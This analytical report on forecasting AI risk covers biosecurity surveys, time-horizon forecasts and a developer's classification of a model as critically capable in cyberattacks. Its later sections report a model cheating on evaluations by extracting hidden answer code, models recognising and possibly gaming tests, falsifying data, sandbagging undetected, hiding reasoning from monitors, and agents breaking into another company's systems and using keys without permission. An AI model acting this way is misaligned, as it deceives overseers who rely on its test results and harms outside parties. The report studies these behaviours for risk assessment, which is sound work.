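The accuracy of the final estimate depends largely on whether the errors in its steps cancel out. Suppose an expert multiplies ten estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. If all ten are too high by that factor of 1.2, the product will be 6.2 times too high. In the pilot, one belief about competition tasks influenced each group's answers throughout, which suggests that errors in the same direction are a real danger.

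In the volcano studies, the Montserrat network almost matched the experts' direct answer, while the Whakaari network forecast far more eruptions than the historical record supported. Researchers can similarly check their figures for cyberattacks without AI against past attacks, but they cannot do this for a model that does not yet exist.

Experts who are asked directly about a model can consider evidence that no test captures, such as a report that criminals are already using it. But as with any reconvened panel, outsiders cannot tell why the estimate changed. Each important model also requires a new panel, while a table prepared in advance gives an estimate on the day the test score arrives.

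The worm study asked both kinds of question, which seems the best of these designs for a case without a historical record. Neither answer can prove the other right, but if the prepared table gives a small increase for a new model and experts who have examined the model expect a large one, the difference shows where to look for a missing step or an unsuitable test.

### Answers without a single probability

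In the pilot, the average estimate for the hardest task was 58%, but every individual estimate was either 38% or at least 70%. As with the tiltmeters on Guadeloupe, the combined figure matched nobody's own estimate. Officials would learn more from two conditional estimates: 38% if skill at competition tasks carries over poorly to real attacks, and 72% if it carries over well.

A developer may not need to decide which group is right. If it had decided to add safeguards whenever the chance of harm exceeded 30%, both groups' estimates would justify adding them. With a limit of 50%, the estimates would lead to opposite decisions, and an uplift study to find out which group was right would be worth paying for. The average of 58% is above that limit, so it would make the decision look settled even though it depended on a question nobody had tested.

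According to Murray and colleagues' paper on method, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) propose another option, which is to report bands that span orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities. Bands suit evidence that supports only a rough estimate, but they can conceal an important change. If a band ran from 1% to 10%, a risk that tripled from 3% to 9% would stay in it, while one that rose from 9% to 11% would move to the next.

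## AI judgments revised as results arrived

An estimate prepared in advance is useful only if someone revisits it when the result is known. Since 2025, several AI results that forecasters had already considered have come in. In the first, a model passed a virology test about five years earlier than most of the forecasters expected.

### A virology test passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. Respondents then estimated the chance again under 13 suppositions about AI. The experts' median rose to 1.5% under the supposition that AI had matched the best of five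 teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of working out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment.

Most respondents did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

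The simplest conclusion would be that the risk is now 1.5%. The 0.3% is an average over futures with and without an early pass, so the two figures are consistent only if the experts gave an early pass at most a 20% chance (0.3/1.5), or less if there is some risk without one. They did think an early pass unlikely, so on their own figures, news of a pass should have raised their estimate of the risk about fivefold.

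There is reason to doubt that it would have. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a short memo on the study from the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that respondents had to suppose AI achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026. Someone who expected the result in the 2030s may have imagined AI advancing quickly in every part of biology. The real result was one high score by one model, whose other limits people could examine.

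No second round of this survey has been found, so it is unclear what the same people would have said once the result had actually occurred. Their answers might also have depended on safeguards. In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies had protected their models against misuse and that the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

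### Asking again after a laboratory trial

The institute did ask people twice in a separate survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. They questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomised trial run by the non-profit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models available in summer 2025. The table shows the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

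| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about equal in size, the results correspond to five successes without AI and four with it. That is strong evidence against a success rate of 27% with AI, but not against a modest benefit. If the true rate with AI had been 10%, a group of 77 would have had about a one in nine chance of producing four successes or fewer.

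Forecasters in the first of these surveys underestimated AI, expecting it to pass the virology test much later than it did, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help novices. A model can answer difficult questions about experiments without making a beginner competent in the laboratory. Anyone who had raised the second set of forecasts to correct for the underestimate in the first would have made them less accurate.

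Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The drop in the median corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.67, a small change compared with the spread of estimates in the first survey, where the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%. Later estimates were closer together, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not fully explain the convergence.

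The first of these surveys is also a rough check on the earlier virology forecast. It took place after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the test, yet the median was 0.3%, not 1.5%. The survey had different respondents and covered a slightly broader event, so it is not a proper repeat, but it does suggest that the earlier experts overstated how much the test result would change opinion. The students studied by Zhao and colleagues made the opposite error, changing their estimates too little when they only supposed a fact was true.

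Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how the next trial's results would change their risk estimates. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Respondents expected a much lower success rate for the AI group, 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These conditional estimates are more useful than the one for the virology test, because they cover several possible results and concern what people can do with AI.

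### The repeated expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the institute surveys repeatedly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure produced by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the time a human expert would take to do a software task that a model completes 80% of the time.

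The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase of 1.6 hours was about 84% of the rise the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

The forecast of 3.4 hours was not yet wrong, but anyone who held it had a reason to raise it, because the record can only stay the same or rise. Suppose an expert had given a 40% chance to a final figure below 3.1 hours, 10% to one between 3.1 and 3.4, and 50% to anything higher. The new reading rules out a figure below 3.1, so the chance of exceeding 3.4 hours rises to 50/60, or 83%. It should probably rise further, because the reading is also evidence that progress is faster than the expert assumed.

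The report gives no second forecast of the horizon, so it doesn't show whether the experts made this revision. Their longer-term forecast seems to need revising too. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the Mythos figure, so even at one doubling a year, the horizon would reach it in autumn 2027.

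The panel revised its view of how much AI will affect society by 2040. The institute first asked in summer 2025, using a ten-point scale on which level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Larger individual changes went in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one.

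The two rounds were nine months apart and a lot of AI news came out in between, so no one can say how much any single result contributed to the revised judgments. The Montserrat elicitations had the same limitation.

The time horizon measures what AI can do, and the ten-point scale measures how much AI changes society, for better or worse, so none of these figures is a forecast of harm. An expert could raise both forecasts because they expect medical advances, while leaving their probability of an epidemic unchanged or lowering it. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

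The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, which is a prediction about the panel's opinion. The survey defined artificial general intelligence roughly as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised an earlier report after criticism of how it handled a question about other people's judgments.

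### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

AI companies also revise judgments about their own models, often without giving a probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, classifies models by their level of dangerous capability and ties safeguards to each level. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

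On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, but the announcement contained no scores. OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and classified Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

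| Date | Judgment | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Pause internal Astra work that lacks stricter security; monitor all of its work as an agent |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Announce a two-week pause in some training; keep the largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | Critical | Plan a release that limits advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers |
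| 3 September | Critical | Release with stronger safeguards and wider monitoring |

The training pause was also a response to a security incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, before announcing the final classification, because it had put new security requirements in place.

The evidence for the Critical classification came from tests and expert-led trials. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser component into working attacks. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor,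 GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving it ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

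Irregular, an outside company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's decision is reasonable, although one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems and Irregular's finding is evidence against the first condition. Astra defeated both of the hardened targets that OpenAI's experts describe, each in less than two days. If OpenAI had waited for many more successes, it would have continued development under weaker controls. Another group could have stayed at "cannot rule out" on the same evidence.

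OpenAI gave no probability that Astra met the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much the August evidence changed its view. If "cannot rule out" meant 30% and "Critical" meant 90%, the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 21. If "cannot rule out" meant 70%, the ratio was about 4.

Nor did either announcement give a probability of harm, and none has turned up in the system card. OpenAI said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", without saying how small the remaining risk was. The card names three kinds of disaster that the company considered:

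- an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software;
- disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure;
- an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars.

These are specific enough to forecast, and the cyber risk models described earlier show one way to do it.

Like New Zealand's alert levels, the classification describes a present state and triggers set actions, which makes it quick to use. But Critical is the framework's highest level, so the classification can't show further increases in capability. A successor that could break into ten times as many systems would receive the same label. OpenAI has not since changed Astra's classification, according to the system card's change log, whose latest entry is dated 29 September. On 22 September OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treats as High, the level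 below.

### One test, three scores

Before OpenAI could compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had struggled to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

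Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out, like leaving a failed instrument blank on Santorini, is safe only if cheating is unrelated to how hard the task is. For Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

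Refusals cause a similar problem in biology tests, because OpenAI trains its models to decline dangerous questions. The table applies the same three rules to two of Astra's results. Astra's figures in the middle row follow from those in the other two rows.

| Scoring of cheating or refusals | Sol's time horizon | Astra, practical knowledge of biothreats | Astra, virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 63% | 56% |
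| Left out | 71 hours | 86% | 60% |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | 90% | 63% |
| OpenAI's warning threshold | None | 80% | 31% |

Astra is far above the virology threshold under every rule, but whether it is above the threshold for practical knowledge depends on the rule used. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit. METR's usual treatment of cheating may instead underestimate a model's full abilities.

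METR considered none of its three estimates robust, so it relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. Staying close to an earlier estimate is sensible when new measurements are unreliable, but it works less well when a model really does break from the trend, which is when officials most need the measurement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

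A forecast about time horizons can have the same ambiguity. If a future record-holding model cheats as much as Sol, the scoring rule could determine whether the expert panel's forecast came true. A table that converts test results into probabilities of harm therefore has to specify the scoring rule along with the score.

### Models that recognise tests

A test result can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, spent three days examining a near-final version of Astra. In 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. For the older GPT-5.5, the share was 28% at the high setting.

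Astra seldom misbehaved in these tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was safe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes a set of tests, while an unsafe model that doesn't recognise them as tests fails 90% of the time. If an unsafe model would never recognise the tests, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for "unsafe" and lowers the probability to 2.4%. If it would recognise them half the time and then behave well, it would pass 55% of the time, and a clean result would lower the probability only to 12%.

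Apollo's percentages cover only what the model wrote down, so they may miss cases where it recognised a test without saying so. The written record is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. On one set of tasks, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may be recognising fewer of them or writing less about them.

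Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, for instance by inventing identities to win developers' trust. It often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly judged that nobody would be hurt, the exercise overstates the danger. The institute did not yet know whether this was the case. It noted that in some real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before breaking the rules.

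Capability tests face the opposite danger, that a model will deliberately score too low. When OpenAI told Astra to do this, the company's monitors sometimes failed to detect it. States have hidden preparations for war on their own initiative, but Astra was following an instruction, so the result shows that it can sometimes underperform undetected without showing that it tends to.

One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step, with another AI model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tasks. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags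 than Sol. Test recognition is therefore a less likely explanation for the difference, although the models could have recognised a test without writing it down.

### What the incidents added

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is an AI model that can use tools and take a series of actions by itself.

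Earlier tests had given some warning. METR had reported Sol's cheating in June, and OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR was reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. METR had concentrated on measuring capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk for current models.

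The break-in at Hugging Face caused harm in a way that most of the forecasts had left out. The cybercrime and worm studies, for example, estimated what human attackers would do with AI, but this harm came from the agents' own actions during a test. No new score could have raised the probability of such harm in those models because they didn't include it, just as Israeli analysts in 1973 didn't include a limited war.

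The incident also revealed a gap in the safeguards. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, and had not covered every test or training run in which a model used tools. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. A forecaster who knew that good safeguards existed, but not where OpenAI used them, would therefore have underestimated the risk.

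OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems more strictly and extending its monitoring. It estimated that the extra monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. It also said it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework. The incident didn't change any model's level, because the levels measure capability and the break-in was mainly evidence about behaviour and containment.

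OpenAI then turned the incident into a test, giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placing a vulnerable server nearby that they had no permission to touch. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the server in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also looked for signs that agents would contact one another. In a sample of Sol's attempts, 43% included speculation about other agents, compared with under 4% for Astra.

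Astra's perfect result does not show that the behaviour has gone. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. A test modelled on one incident is good at detecting a repeat, but may miss a similar failure in a slightly different setting. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a model with no observed failures is not necessarily reliable in other settings.

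An incident is stronger evidence that something can happen than a test is, because its setting was real. But it is much weaker evidence of how often that thing will happen. As with surprise attacks, a forecaster estimating frequency also needs to know how many comparable cases ended without an incident.

The replayed coding tasks do provide such a total. Astra's 34 serious flags amount to roughly 630 per million tasks. In one example OpenAI describes, Astra took a password-like key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission. None of the described examples was a break-in at another company. The rate is a useful starting point for forecasting this kind of overreach inside a company, but a forecaster would still need to estimate how often it leads to serious harm.
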